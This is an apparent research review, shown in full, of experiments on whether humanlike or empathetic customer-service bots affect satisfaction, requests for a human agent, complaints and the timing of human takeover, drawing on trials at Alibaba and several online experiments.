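| Filler words, such as "so, um" | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Responses are observed behaviour, while willingness to take the order is a stated intention.

In the versions without disclosure, the bot introduced itself only as the platform's dispatcher, so a driver could easily have taken it for a person. The "ums" may have worked partly by making that mistake more likely. The calls with disclosure avoid most of this problem because drivers had heard that they were talking to an AI. Humanlike speech still made drivers much more likely to stay on the line in these calls, raising the response rate by about 13 points, from 11.1 points below that of the plain undisclosed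 bot to 1.8 points above it.

The platform later adopted the humanlike speech. Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change and found that responses rose by 6.8 points and willingness to take an order by 12.4 points. This suggests the effect lasted beyond the experiment, but there was no comparison group, so other changes at the same time may have contributed.

The experiment can't show whether a humanlike bot reduces requests for a person, because the script already offered contact with one. In the sample calls, drivers often ask what the job pays. The bot answers that someone will discuss the price later, then offers to have a dispatcher get in touch. A successful call ends with a promise of human contact, so the driver has little reason to ask for it. If anything, the humanlike bot made more work for people, since more drivers agreed to take the next step.

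A newer paper, *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports five randomised field experiments that used 123,946 outbound bot calls to measure how well different voices persuaded people. No voice worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones both persuaded people better than a flirtatious one. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. Results also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came at a weekend.

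All of these voices were humanlike in some sense, but they persuaded people to different degrees. A company that finds one warm voice reduces requests for a person shouldn't assume that another will. Maximising persuasion in a service bot is also worrying, because a voice good at persuading customers to buy might also be good at persuading them that a wrong refund is right, although Jia and colleagues did not test this.

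### Choosing between a bot and a person at the start

Some customers ask for a person before they have tried the bot. Kagan and colleagues, whose survey on waiting times and solved problems appeared earlier, studied this choice in three online experiments published in 2025. Participants received a fixed payment and had to sit through some of the waits they had chosen, so a bad choice wasted their time.

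In the basic set-up, participants could choose a live agent, which meant waiting in line and then getting a certain solution. Or they could choose a bot, which answered at once but failed with a known probability. After a failure they had to wait in line for an agent anyway. The average time with the bot is therefore:

time with the bot + chance of failure × (wait in line + time with the agent)

Suppose every stage takes 20 seconds, so the live agent always takes 40 seconds in total. A bot that succeeds half the time also takes 40 seconds on average (20 + 0.5 × 40). If the bot succeeds 75% of the time, its average falls to 30 seconds, and someone who cares only about average time should choose it.

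When the bot was faster on average, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than time savings alone would predict.

Most of this reluctance came from the two-stage process rather than from dealing with a bot. When the researchers removed the labels and offered two unnamed ways of waiting, one with a single stage and one that might need a second, people still avoided the two-stage option. They did so even when there was no uncertainty and the average times were unchanged. In those conditions they chose it about 4.4 times out of 11, compared with the 5.5 expected if they cared only about saving time. Adding uncertainty put them off further. Kagan and colleagues call this combination gatekeeper aversion, meaning that people dislike going through a first stage that may only pass them on to a second.

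The word "chatbot" had little effect by itself. When the process and performance were identical, about half of participants chose the live agent (56 of 113 in one test and 49 of 100 in another). The label began to matter when the waits were twice as long. In a later experiment, participants chose the bot about seven percentage points less often when research assistants played the live agents in a real chat than when the agent was simulated, so a real person apparently has some appeal that the label alone does not.

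A customer who types "agent" as soon as the chat opens may be making a sensible guess that the bot will only delay them. After a few bots that asked for an account number, failed and sent them to the back of a queue, people learn to skip the bot. A warm greeting doesn't shorten the queue, so it probably does little for these customers. It might still help with customers who are undecided. Kagan and colleagues note that they did not model the language and style of service interactions, so their experiments don't show whether it does.

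Two other remedies helped in tests. Showing people the average time for each option made them choose the bot more often when waits were long. When waits were short, it helped if the bot admitted that it couldn't solve a problem instead of always suggesting an answer. Admitting failure is also good for oversight, because the customer doesn't have to detect the mistake before a person gets involved.

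Kagan and colleagues used the participants' choices to model staffing costs. The estimated cost fell by 11.5% to 14.7% when customers whom the bot had failed waited 10% less than people who had gone straight to an agent. Combining this with both remedies saved up to 19.7%. These estimates come from a model rather than a company's accounts, and the participants had no real problem to solve. But the results suggest that a company can save money by making escalation easier, since people are more willing to try a bot when they lose less if it fails.

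### What a direct test would take

A search found no 2025 or 2026 trial that randomised a service bot's style and counted transfers to a person. Three studies come close. The Alibaba experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted escalations but did not vary style. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another Alibaba trial, randomised human agents' access to an AI assistant, so it did not test a bot's style with customers. Jia and colleagues varied style, but on calls that the company made rather than received.

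The missing trial would not be especially hard to run. A company would give the same language-model bot a plain style and a humanlike one, keep its tools, policies, disclosure and information about staff identical, and randomly assign customers to one version. Suppose 3.3% of customers ask for a person when the bot is plain, as in the telecom chats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.2%, the company would need about 3,500 chats with each version. The German-led team that studied Lisa collected more than that in two weeks. Detecting a smaller fall, from 3.3% to 3.0%, would take about 53,000 chats with each version, which a large retailer or bank could still easily collect.

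Counting requests for a person would show whether style changes what customers do, but not whether the change is good. To judge that, someone would also have to check a random sample of chats for errors, including chats in which the customer left without asking for a person. If the warm and plain bots made equally many mistakes, but customers asked for a person less often after the warm bot's mistakes, the company would have direct evidence that a humanlike style hides errors. Studying formal complaints would require a longer follow-up and a larger sample, because complaints are rarer than requests for a person and can arrive weeks later.

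## Does an empathetic bot calm customers after something has gone wrong?

Most complaints start with a failure, such as a broken product, a late parcel or a wrong bill. The drivers and clothes sellers in the company trials had no such grievance, so most of the evidence on upset customers comes from experiments in which people imagine one. In some of these experiments a warm bot calmed people down, but in others a humanlike or sympathetic bot made customers think worse of the service. Whether the bot solves the problem seems to matter more than its manner.

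### Angry customers and a bot called Jamie

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) begins with 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company's bot and its customers in one European country. The bot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman, and a profile page with likes and dislikes. Every customer got the same bot, so the researchers had no plain version to compare it with. They counted how often customers used the bot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person, and measured anger by the share of angry words in each customer's messages.

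Customers who used the bot's name tended to give lower star ratings if they were angry, but there was no significant link among customers who used no angry words. These are satisfaction scores from real customers, but the comparison is weak. The link among angry customers only just reached statistical significance, and people may start using a bot's name in exasperation after it has failed them.

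Four online experiments then varied the bot. Participants imagined that they wanted a camera for a trip. In the first experiment, the camera had arrived broken and the replacement would come too late. In the other three, they had not bought it yet and needed to know whether it had a particular feature and when it would arrive. In the angry version, they had also been put on hold and passed between staff. Participants then had a simulated chat, partly typed and partly through menus, with either a plain bot called "the Automated Customer Service Center" or a humanlike one called "Jamie", which had a picture and referred to itself as "I".

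Both bots gave the same help, so they did not differ in capability. Disclosure probably didn't matter much either. Only the plain bot had "automated" in its name, but in the experiment where participants were asked, they were about equally sure they had talked to a bot whichever version they got.

| Participants analysed | What angry participants rated | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
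| 197 | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| 365 | The company, out of 7, after an unclear answer | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| 171 | Intention to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| 302 | The company, out of 7, with no warning about the bot's limits | 4.63 | 3.90 |

The participant numbers cover each whole experiment, including people who read a calmer story, got a clear answer or saw a warning. If the groups were about equal in size, the gaps in the first three rows are roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small-to-medium effect. All the outcomes are satisfaction scores, opinions or stated intentions.

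Participants who read the calmer story were slightly more satisfied with Jamie, the humanlike bot, than with the plain bot (3.44 against 3.16), but the difference was not significant. In an extra experiment that made people sad instead of angry, Jamie scored clearly higher than the plain bot (2.53 against 1.90). The harm therefore seems specific to anger rather than to bad moods in general. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, pushes people to blame and punish.

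Solving the problem also seemed to remove the harm. In the second experiment, participants who got a direct answer to their question and confirmation that the camera would arrive in time rated the company about the same whichever bot they had used. This finding is tentative, because the test of whether a solution changed the effect of style fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

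The same experiment included a bot that had Jamie's name and first-person speech but no picture. Participants rated its company 4.69, which was between the ratings for the other two bots and not significantly different from either. A company that replaces a bot's human name with a product name but keeps the face may therefore remove only part of the effect.

### Would a warning help?

The third experiment supports the idea that a humanlike bot raises expectations it can't meet. Before the chat, participants expected more from Jamie than from the plain bot (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7). Afterwards, they rated the two bots' performance about the same (3.88 against 4.09). Angry and calm participants were both disappointed, but only the angry ones became less willing to buy. The evidence that disappointment caused this drop is weaker, because a test of whether disappointment mattered more for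 angry people than for calm ones was not significant.

In the final experiment, some participants read a warning that the bot would do its best, but that some situations were too complex for it and they shouldn't get their hopes too high. The warning included the words "just a bot" for both bots. Among participants who read it, the company scored 4.32 with the humanlike bot and 4.25 with the plain one, so the gap disappeared. This result is the basis for the researchers' advice to play down what a humanlike bot can do.

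The warning closed the gap partly by lowering the plain bot's score. The humanlike bot's rating rose from 3.90 to 4.32, but the plain bot's fell from 4.63 to 4.25, and the warning had no significant effect overall. The plain bot with no warning scored highest in the experiment. If a company knows that its customers are angry, it may do better to drop the bot's name and face than to keep them and add a warning.

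The five studies agree, but none is very strong evidence alone. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The studies' p-values for whether the effect of style depended on anger, a solution or a warning all fell between 0.02 and 0.07. If the effect were solid, at least one or two results would probably be clearer. The bots also followed scripts or, at the phone company, matched messages to known topics. Crolic and colleagues expected the difference between angry and calm customers to shrink as bots got better at the job.

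None of this shows whether angry customers would ask for a person. In the versions where the bot's answer was unclear, the script ended by telling every participant that a service representative would contact them, so nobody had to ask for one.

### When the bot mirrors the customer's feelings

Jamie's humanlike features were a name, a picture and first-person speech. Expressed empathy is a separate feature that a company could add even to a bot with no name. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested it in the three experiments that produced the South Florida finding on reactance, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2026.

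According to the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. This discomfort made the bot seem less competent and lowered ratings of service quality and satisfaction. Empathy still helped when it came from a human worker, so the words themselves were evidently not the problem.

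Some participants talked to a live language-model bot, so clumsy scripts alone don't explain the result. The research measured only perceptions and ratings, and it doesn't show how large the harm would be in a company's own service chats.

Research outside customer service also suggests that the source of the sympathy matters more than its wording. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, note that people often judge AI replies more empathetic than human ones when they don't know who wrote them. But people feel less heard when they learn that a reply came from AI. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after replies from language models (an average score of 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15). Telling customers that they are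 talking to a bot therefore keeps them from mistaking it for a person, but may also make its empathy irritate them.

The type of problem may also matter. *The Feeling Skills Gap* reports three experiments that compared a voice AI agent with a human agent after a service failure. People thought the company cared less about its customers when the AI handled the problem, but only if the task called for emotional skills. On analytical tasks, the AI did about as well as the human. The experiments didn't vary the AI's style, so they don't show whether a plainer AI would have done better on the emotional tasks.

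### Cheerfulness has a different effect

*Bots with Feelings*, an earlier study by Han, Yin and Zhang, examined positive emotion using bots that said they were happy or delighted to help. In the first of three experiments, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order, according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022). The researchers presented the agent as either a human or a bot, and its language was either cheerful or neutral. Carrier Management reported that cheerfulness improved ratings of the supposed human but made no difference to ratings of the bot.

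In *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, an interview in McGill University's Delve, Han explained that people catch some of a bot's good mood, as they would a person's. But they also find it odd for a machine to express a feeling they believe it can't have, and the two reactions cancel out. The balance depends on the relationship customers expect. People who see the exchange as a simple transaction are more likely to find the emotion out of place.

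These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. People have since used chatty language models for years, so a cheerful bot may no longer surprise them, which would weaken their negative reaction to cheerfulness. It wouldn't necessarily make them more comfortable with a bot that comments on their anger, and the newer experiments suggest that many are still uncomfortable with this.

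### Experiments in which warmth helped

The strongest challenge to these findings comes from *Effect of AI Chatbot's Interactivity on Consumers' Negative Word-of-Mouth Intention* (Yim, 2024), in which 300 people chatted live with a bot after a product failed. The experiment varied "social interactivity" and "message interactivity", setting each to high or low. More of either made the bot seem more empathetic, eased participants' anger and lowered their intention to speak badly of the company to others.

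Some of this benefit may have come from the bot being more capable. Message interactivity usually means how closely each reply follows from what the other person has just written. If a customer writes "the handle snapped off", a bot that asks about the handle is more useful, as well as more pleasant, than one that sends a general paragraph about returns. Yim's result is therefore good evidence that responsive conversation calms people, but weaker evidence that a sympathetic tone does so by itself.

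A 2024 experiment in China came closer to testing tone, and its result was almost the opposite of Crolic and colleagues'. It adapted their camera story, asking 141 participants to imagine a failed order for running shoes and then look at screenshots of a chat. Those who saw a sociable bot, which made small talk and offered encouragement, rated their satisfaction at 3.80 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for those who saw a businesslike bot. They also reported more trust and a stronger intention to shop there again.

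Both bots had a robot picture, so perhaps participants got the warmth without the inflated expectations that came with Jamie's human face. Warmth also appeared to help most when the bot had disappointed people most, which would contradict Crolic's explanation. This result is hard to interpret because the disappointment score depended partly on how participants rated the bot after seeing its messages, and the bot's style could have changed those ratings.

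Rohden and Espartel, in *Emotional artificial intelligence* (2026), reported three experiments with 643 people, 579 of them in the main tests and the rest probably in a pretest. Participants read a scenario in which a bot tracked a parcel, reserved a restaurant table or booked a hotel. The more empathetic version raised satisfaction by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 5 and made people more willing to recommend the service. It also made the bot seem somewhat more competent, whereas Han and colleagues found the reverse with upset customers.

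But nothing had gone wrong in these scenarios. The parcel was awaiting delivery, and the bot showed empathy by saying it hoped to help find it. The hotel bot called the suite a great choice for a wedding anniversary. Both bots were being friendly to contented customers, so we can infer little about how empathy would affect someone whose parcel has gone missing.

A fourth, very small study used a language model. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to imagine a computer problem and a mood, then talk to a live bot running on GPT-3.5. One version adjusted its tone to the emotion in each message, while the other kept a stoic tone. Participants trusted the emotional version more (4.14 against 3.13 out of 5) and rated it as more knowledgeable.

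The emotional bot did not calm people any better, though. Negative feelings fell after the chat from an average of 2.49 to 1.90 out of 5, and two-thirds of participants said the bot had solved their problem. Neither result differed significantly between the versions. A study this small could easily miss a real effect, and the participants knew the researchers personally. Still, the pattern is worrying for oversight, because people thought more highly of a bot that was no better at solving their problem.

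### What might explain the disagreement

Whether empathy helps may depend on what caused the failure. Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, proposed that sympathy about a bad purchase helps because it makes the bot seem warmer, but sympathy about the bot's own failure hurts because it makes the bot seem less competent. "I'm sorry your camera arrived broken" is about somebody else's mistake, whereas "I'm sorry I keep misunderstanding you" reminds the customer that the bot can't do its job.

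The researchers called their laboratory evidence for this only suggestive. The idea fits Yim's result, in which the product had failed and the bot was there to help. It doesn't explain why Jamie lowered ratings, since that bot had caused neither the original problem nor the time on hold, but Jamie's distinguishing feature was its persona, not sympathy. In the 2022 paper, empathy could help or hurt depending on what it was about, but the same team's later experiments found less favorable results for bots that mirror negative feelings.

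Whether the bot solves the problem probably matters more than whether it sounds empathetic. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), Labat, Demeester and Hoste collected 2,148 typed conversations from 179 people who thought they were talking to an automated agent. In this "Wizard of Oz" experiment, human operators wrote all the replies. The conversations were about flights, online shopping, travel agencies and phone services.

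When operators explained something, asked for information or offered practical help, customers often responded neutrally or with gratitude. Apologies and empathy were "less restorative" and often left customers angry, annoyed or still wanting something. The reactions were judged from what customers wrote, which is better evidence than asking people how they would feel. But the operators chose when to apologise, and the researchers had told them to steer some conversations towards a bad ending. They may have apologised most to people who were already annoyed, so the apologies may not have caused the poor reactions.

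Language-model bots have their own version of this problem. In *ServiceBench*, a test of complaint handling with 2,500 scenarios, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, scored AI agents on three kinds of fairness that customers care about:

- Distributive justice, or whether the remedy was appropriate.
- Procedural justice, or whether the process was good.
- Interactional justice, or how well the agent treated the customer.

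The agents were better at remedies than at treating people well. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scored 18.9% higher on the remedy than on interpersonal treatment.

The test suggests improving the agents' procedure rather than adding sympathetic phrases. Agents often offered compensation before they had found out what had happened. When the researchers gave GPT-5 guidance on procedure, its score for interpersonal treatment rose from 3.17 to 3.86 out of 5, a larger gain than in its score for the process itself. Customers may feel well treated when an agent asks sensible questions and follows up the answers, even if it says little about their feelings. However, the customers were simulated, and a language model did the scoring. The agents also included older models, so the newest ones may do better.

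The wording matters too, because "warm" meant quite different behaviour in these experiments. Rohden and Espartel's bots offered compliments and good wishes, the Chinese shoe bot made small talk, and the bots in the *MIS Quarterly* experiments commented on customers' negative feelings. Only the last requires an upset customer to accept that a machine has read their emotions. *The double-edged sword of artificial empathy* reports that sympathetic statements can raise satisfaction in an ordinary service chat but lower it when the bot unexpectedly tries to sell something. An offer to upgrade may be especially unwelcome to a customer who has just received an apology.

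Differences in anger would explain why a style can look good on average and still harm the people most likely to complain. Crolic and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of call-centre interactions involve hostile, angry customers. Suppose that those 20% rate Jamie 0.49 stars lower and the other 80% rate it 0.28 stars higher, as calm participants did in their first experiment. Average satisfaction would rise by about 0.13 stars, and a company that tracks only the average wouldn't see the harm to angry customers. This is only an illustration, because the gain among calm participants wasn't statistically significant.

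Whether the chats were imagined or live does not explain much of the mixed results. In imagined or simulated chats, Jamie did harm and the sociable shoe bot helped. In live chats, warmth eased anger in Yim's experiment, but mirrored emotion backfired in the South Florida research. Live chats are more realistic, but most of these participants were still pretending to have a problem. Someone who has really lost £200 might be much less patient with a bot that says it understands.

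### Feelings, intentions and complaints filed

Yim's question about negative word of mouth is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring an intention to complain. None counted formal complaints or requests to speak to a person. The table shows what they measured instead.

| Source | Outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crolic and colleagues | Satisfaction, opinion of the company, willingness to buy | Satisfaction scores, opinions and stated intentions |
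| University of South Florida | Perceived competence, service quality, satisfaction | Perceptions and satisfaction scores |
| Yim | Anger, willingness to criticise the company to others | Reported feelings and stated intentions |
| Rohden and Espartel | Satisfaction, willingness to recommend the service | Satisfaction scores and stated intentions |
| Brun and colleagues | Mood, trust, willingness to use the bot again | Reported feelings and stated intentions |
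| Labat and colleagues | Emotion in customers' messages | Observed wording, as labelled by readers |

Negative word of mouth is a poor proxy for complaints because it reaches a different audience. A customer can tell ten friends about a broken kettle without telling the manufacturer. If a warm bot makes people less inclined to vent to friends, they might also drop the complaint, or they might have more patience for the complaints form. We can't tell which from Yim's experiment.

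We also can't infer complaints from a lower intention to buy. In Hirschman's terms, it predicts exit (leaving), and customers who leave may never use voice (complaining). Crolic's results are consistent with angry participants complaining less with the humanlike bot, because they had given up on the company, or more, because they wanted to punish it.

Saying you intend to complain also takes less effort than filing a complaint, which can mean finding an order number, writing an account of what happened and waiting weeks for a reply. Someone who is furious at the end of a chat may calm down by the evening, while someone owed a large sum may persist for months even if the chat left them calm. The amount at stake and the ease of complaining could well matter more than a half-point difference on a satisfaction scale.

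Satisfaction scores from real customers reflect real failures rather than imagined ones, but most customers don't give a score. Only 7.5% of the phone company's chats in Crolic's data were rated. Angrier customers were slightly less likely to leave a rating in the main analysis, although an alternative analysis showed a weak link in the opposite direction. Long chats were more likely to be rated. The scores therefore describe a small and unusual group, and formal complaints come from another small group that may hardly overlap with it.

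Even requests for a person can be a poor guide to complaints, as they were when the telecom company switched to voice AI. A questionnaire about how customers feel is unlikely to predict those requests or complaints precisely.

Researchers could fix much of this without a company's help. They could repeat Crolic's experiments but end the chat with a button for reaching a person and a link to a complaints form, instead of an automatic promise of contact. Participants could lose part of their payment when the bot gets a refund wrong and recover it only by complaining, which would take a few minutes. This would give them a real, if small, reason to be annoyed, and the researchers could count how many pressed the button, filled in the form or accepted the loss.

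## When a bot fails, how soon do people step in, and does it help?

Most laboratory studies of angry customers end before a human worker can address the problem. The Taobao experiment that supplied the refund case let researchers follow real customers from the bot to the worker who took over, and then count repeat contacts. The bot's style never varied, so the results concern only how well people repair a bot's failures.

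### How Alibaba divided the work

In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 service workers to supervise the bot, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August, after two weeks of measurements without the bot.

The bot took only chats that Alibaba labelled as suitable for it, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Most of these were about payments or promotions. The supervising workers still handled all their other chats from start to finish, and typically had about three open at once.

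The bot used the customer's order and earlier chats to guess the problem, asked follow-up questions, and then followed a standard operating procedure, which set out the approved actions and reply templates for that kind of request. It could therefore converse fairly freely but had little room to improvise a remedy.

Either of the two monitoring programs described earlier could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in without an alert. After taking over, the worker was responsible for finishing the chat.

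### Faster chats, lower ratings

Alibaba randomly assigned workers either to supervise the bot or to join a control group, so the fairest test compares all the suitable chats of the two groups. The supervising workers' chats were about 15% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower out of 5. Repeat contact was 2.3 percentage points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

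That last result is uncertain, because its margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. When the researchers averaged the data by hour instead of by day, they estimated a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The bot clearly didn't cause a collapse in problem-solving, but it may have led a few more customers to come back for a second try.

The supervising workers' chats that didn't involve the bot were 1.8% shorter and had satisfaction scores 0.09 points higher, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out, and neither satisfaction scores nor repeat contact changed significantly.

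### Results by type of escalation

The researchers then grouped 11,069 of the bot's chats by whether and how they reached a person. They matched each one to a control-group chat that a human had handled throughout. The customers in each pair had the same kind of problem and began with about the same urgency and negative feeling, and the workers had similar records.

| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating out of 5 |
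|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found a request beyond the bot's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Monitor found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

The published paper reports duration changes of 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. These are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when small, so the table converts them to percentages.

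Human help worked well when the bot reached the limits of its abilities. Customers waited longer but rated the service about the same as customers who had a person from the start, and they were no more likely to return. Frustrated customers fared much worse, even after a person took over.

Frustrated customers account for less than a fifth of the overall fall in ratings, though, when each group's rating change is weighted by its share of chats. About two-thirds of the fall comes from chats that never reached a person.

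These comparisons are weaker than the randomised one because each chat's label depends on how the chat goes. For example, suppose 100 customers open with the same polite question about a payment, and 20 of them are impatient people who will get annoyed with anyone. If the bot handles the chats, the monitor puts those 20 in the frustration group. The researchers then match them to control customers who opened just as politely, most of whom are patient. The frustration group would probably still give lower ratings, even if the workers who took over did a perfect job.

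For chats with no escalation, the bias should favour the bot, because monitors and supervisors had removed many of its troublesome chats, while the matched human workers had to handle theirs. Customers still rated the bot's chats 0.858 points lower, so the real gap could be larger.

The same bias makes the repeat-contact result less reassuring. Across the four groups, repeat contact rose by an average of about 0.1 points, weighted by group size, compared with 2.3 points in the randomised comparison. Chance could explain the difference, but the matched comparison may also be missing some of the customers who had to come back. Repeat contact also doesn't capture customers who believed a wrong answer.

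### Late takeovers and worker effort

Frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat, after customers' messages had become quite negative. People usually stepped in much sooner when a request was beyond the bot's abilities or a supervisor chose to take over.

The share of each chat that workers handled gives a rough idea of how soon they stepped in. They handled an average of 43% of the exchanges after a frustration alert, compared with 65% after an alert about the bot's abilities and 60% when a supervisor stepped in. That works out to nearly seven exchanges with the bot before a frustration alert and three or four in the other cases.

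The frustrated customers were not angry when they started the chat. Their opening messages scored 1.73 for negative feeling on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5, compared with 1.84 for customers whose requests turned out to be beyond the bot's abilities. Their frustration seems to have developed mostly during the chat, so a company could not have identified them from their first message.

Workers also seemed to put in less effort after a frustration alert. The researchers used a language model to score what workers wrote after taking over, and checked samples of its scores against human judgments.

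| After the worker took over | Frustration alert | Alert about the bot's abilities | Supervisor stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Seeking information, out of 3 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions, out of 3 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Share of workers who took the initiative | 44% | 58% | 57% |
| Empathy, out of 3 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

Workers were about as sympathetic to frustrated customers as to others, but they did less to solve the frustrated customers' problems. The researchers suggest learned helplessness as the explanation, in which people stop trying because they have come to believe it won't help. A worker who takes over a chat with a furious customer might decide that nothing will satisfy them, apologise and move on.

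This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask workers what they were thinking. After seven exchanges, the bot may have collected the order number and a screenshot, leaving the worker fewer questions to ask. An angry customer may also leave before the worker can offer much. Most of the differences are modest. Workers sent about one fewer message out of ten, and their replies were only a second slower than after an alert about the bot's abilities, a difference within the margin of error. The drop in initiative is the best evidence that workers behaved differently.

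It's also unclear how much harm the delay itself did. Chats that supervisors took over early turned out better than those with frustration alerts, but supervisors may have picked the chats they thought they could save. To separate the effect of the delay from differences between customers, Alibaba would have to randomise when the alert went off, so that some frustrated customers reached a person after three exchanges and similar ones after six.

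A company could also appoint full-time supervisors, who might notice trouble sooner than someone with other chats open. The researchers warn that these workers could lose touch with ordinary problems and would spend all day with customers the bot had annoyed. The company would also lose the small improvement in the other chats.

### Did customers dislike the bot's style?

Customers gave low ratings to chats that the bot finished alone but were no more likely to return. The researchers infer that the rating gap probably reflects how the bot communicated rather than how well it solved problems. If so, it would be evidence from a real company that style matters. But they did not compare two bot styles or test whether a measure of the bot's style predicted the ratings.

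Customers may think less of a service because a bot provides it. According to a guide from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, people rated chatbots 8.5% lower than humans for the same service because they saw the bots as a way to cut costs. For Taobao's average rating of 3.57, 8.5% is about 0.3 points, roughly a third of the gap. This could only have affected customers who realised they were talking to a bot. Some may have been unsure, since the Alibaba researchers mention customers who came to doubt the identity of whoever was serving them.

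The bot may also have given worse answers that didn't lead customers to contact support again. A human worker might find a forgotten coupon or waive a small fee, while the bot follows its procedure and correctly says no. Both chats settle the matter, but the customer has good reason to prefer the first. Customers may also find a chat abrupt if it ends in half the usual time.

Customers rated only 17% of all chats in the study, and the comparison for chats with no escalation rests on 1,208 ratings from 7,748 chats. In the frustration group and its matched chats, customers rated 23%, which suggests that upset customers were keener to leave a rating. The researchers found that the overall response rate stayed stable during the trial, but the bot's chats were such a small part of the total that a change in who rated them could easily have gone unnoticed.

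If style did lower the ratings, it was probably not because the bot lacked polite phrases. In the refund case, the bot apologised and, like the human worker, called the customer "dear", but only the worker found the missing fee. This is only one chat, in which the bot failed, but it shows how hard it can be to separate a pleasant manner from useful help.

### Could a soothing bot delay human help?

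A bot's soothing manner may keep customers calm while their problem remains unsolved, so a frustration monitor might flag them later. Suppose the monitor alerts a worker when a message scores 3 out of 5 for negative feeling. With a plain bot, a customer's messages might score 1, 2 and 3, so the worker arrives after the third. With a sympathetic bot, they might score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the same mistake lasts two exchanges longer. If delay makes recovery harder, the customer would be worse off with the sympathetic bot.

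This is conjecture, because nobody appears to have tested whether a humanlike style delays frustration alerts.

The evidence on whether a warm manner keeps people's wording calm is mixed. Lazebnik and colleagues found that politeness lasted longer when an AI system had a humanlike picture, which gives the idea some support. But when Labat and colleagues had human operators play the bot, a highly engaged approach meant to lift customers' mood led to almost the same emotional outcomes as a less engaged one. The operators said it was hard to steer conversations towards a positive rather than a neutral ending. This study tested how customers' wording changed, which is what a frustration monitor relies on, so its result counts against the idea.

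An empathetic bot could even bring a person in sooner. If its sympathy irritates the customer, as in the South Florida experiments, the monitor may call a worker before the bot does much damage. The company would see more frustration alerts and might conclude that the bot had got worse, although customers were getting help earlier.

Some customers may never show the frustration that a monitor looks for. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024) found in *When chatbots fail* that people coped with chatbot failures in several ways, including accepting the failure and withdrawing. Some described a feeling of passive defeat.

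At Alibaba, if the bot's soothing manner delayed human help, it probably did so in a minority of chats. Frustration alerts and supervisors' decisions together accounted for 21% of the bot's chats, and supervisors sometimes stepped in for technical reasons. The far more common alerts about the bot's abilities depended on what customers asked for, not on how upset they sounded. The risk of delay would be greater at a company whose only safeguard is a frustration monitor.

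### When the person has AI help too

A company can also keep a person in charge of every reply and use AI to help write it. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, describe a tool that a US meal-delivery company gave its chat agents in 2021. The tool suggested replies that expressed empathy by offering help, apologizing, validating the customer's feelings and expressing thanks. Agents could use a suggestion or ignore it, and the company did not tell customers that AI was involved.

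Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment covering 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats. The company gave agents access to the tool on randomly chosen dates, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents replied 22% faster with the tool, and their messages contained more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest increase in empathy. For a hypothetical brand-new agent, the estimated fall in reply time was about 70%.

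Customers' messages also became more positive by the end of the chat, by an average of about 0.45 points on a scale with a top score of 2. This score is based on customers' wording and doesn't directly measure whether they got what they wanted. Agents usually finished by asking if they could help with anything else, and a customer who answers "Thank you" may just be polite.

*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that, for the same relative increase in each type of message, agents' empathetic messages had five times as large an association with customers ending a chat in a positive mood as their solutions did. This may overstate the effect of empathy, because the company did not randomise the types of message, and the language model that classified them sometimes counted ordinary greetings as empathy. The result also fits poorly with Labat and colleagues'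 finding that practical help worked better than apologies. But if the pattern is real, a kind message can make a chat look successful without doing much to fix the problem, so customers' mood may be an unreliable measure of whether the problem was solved.

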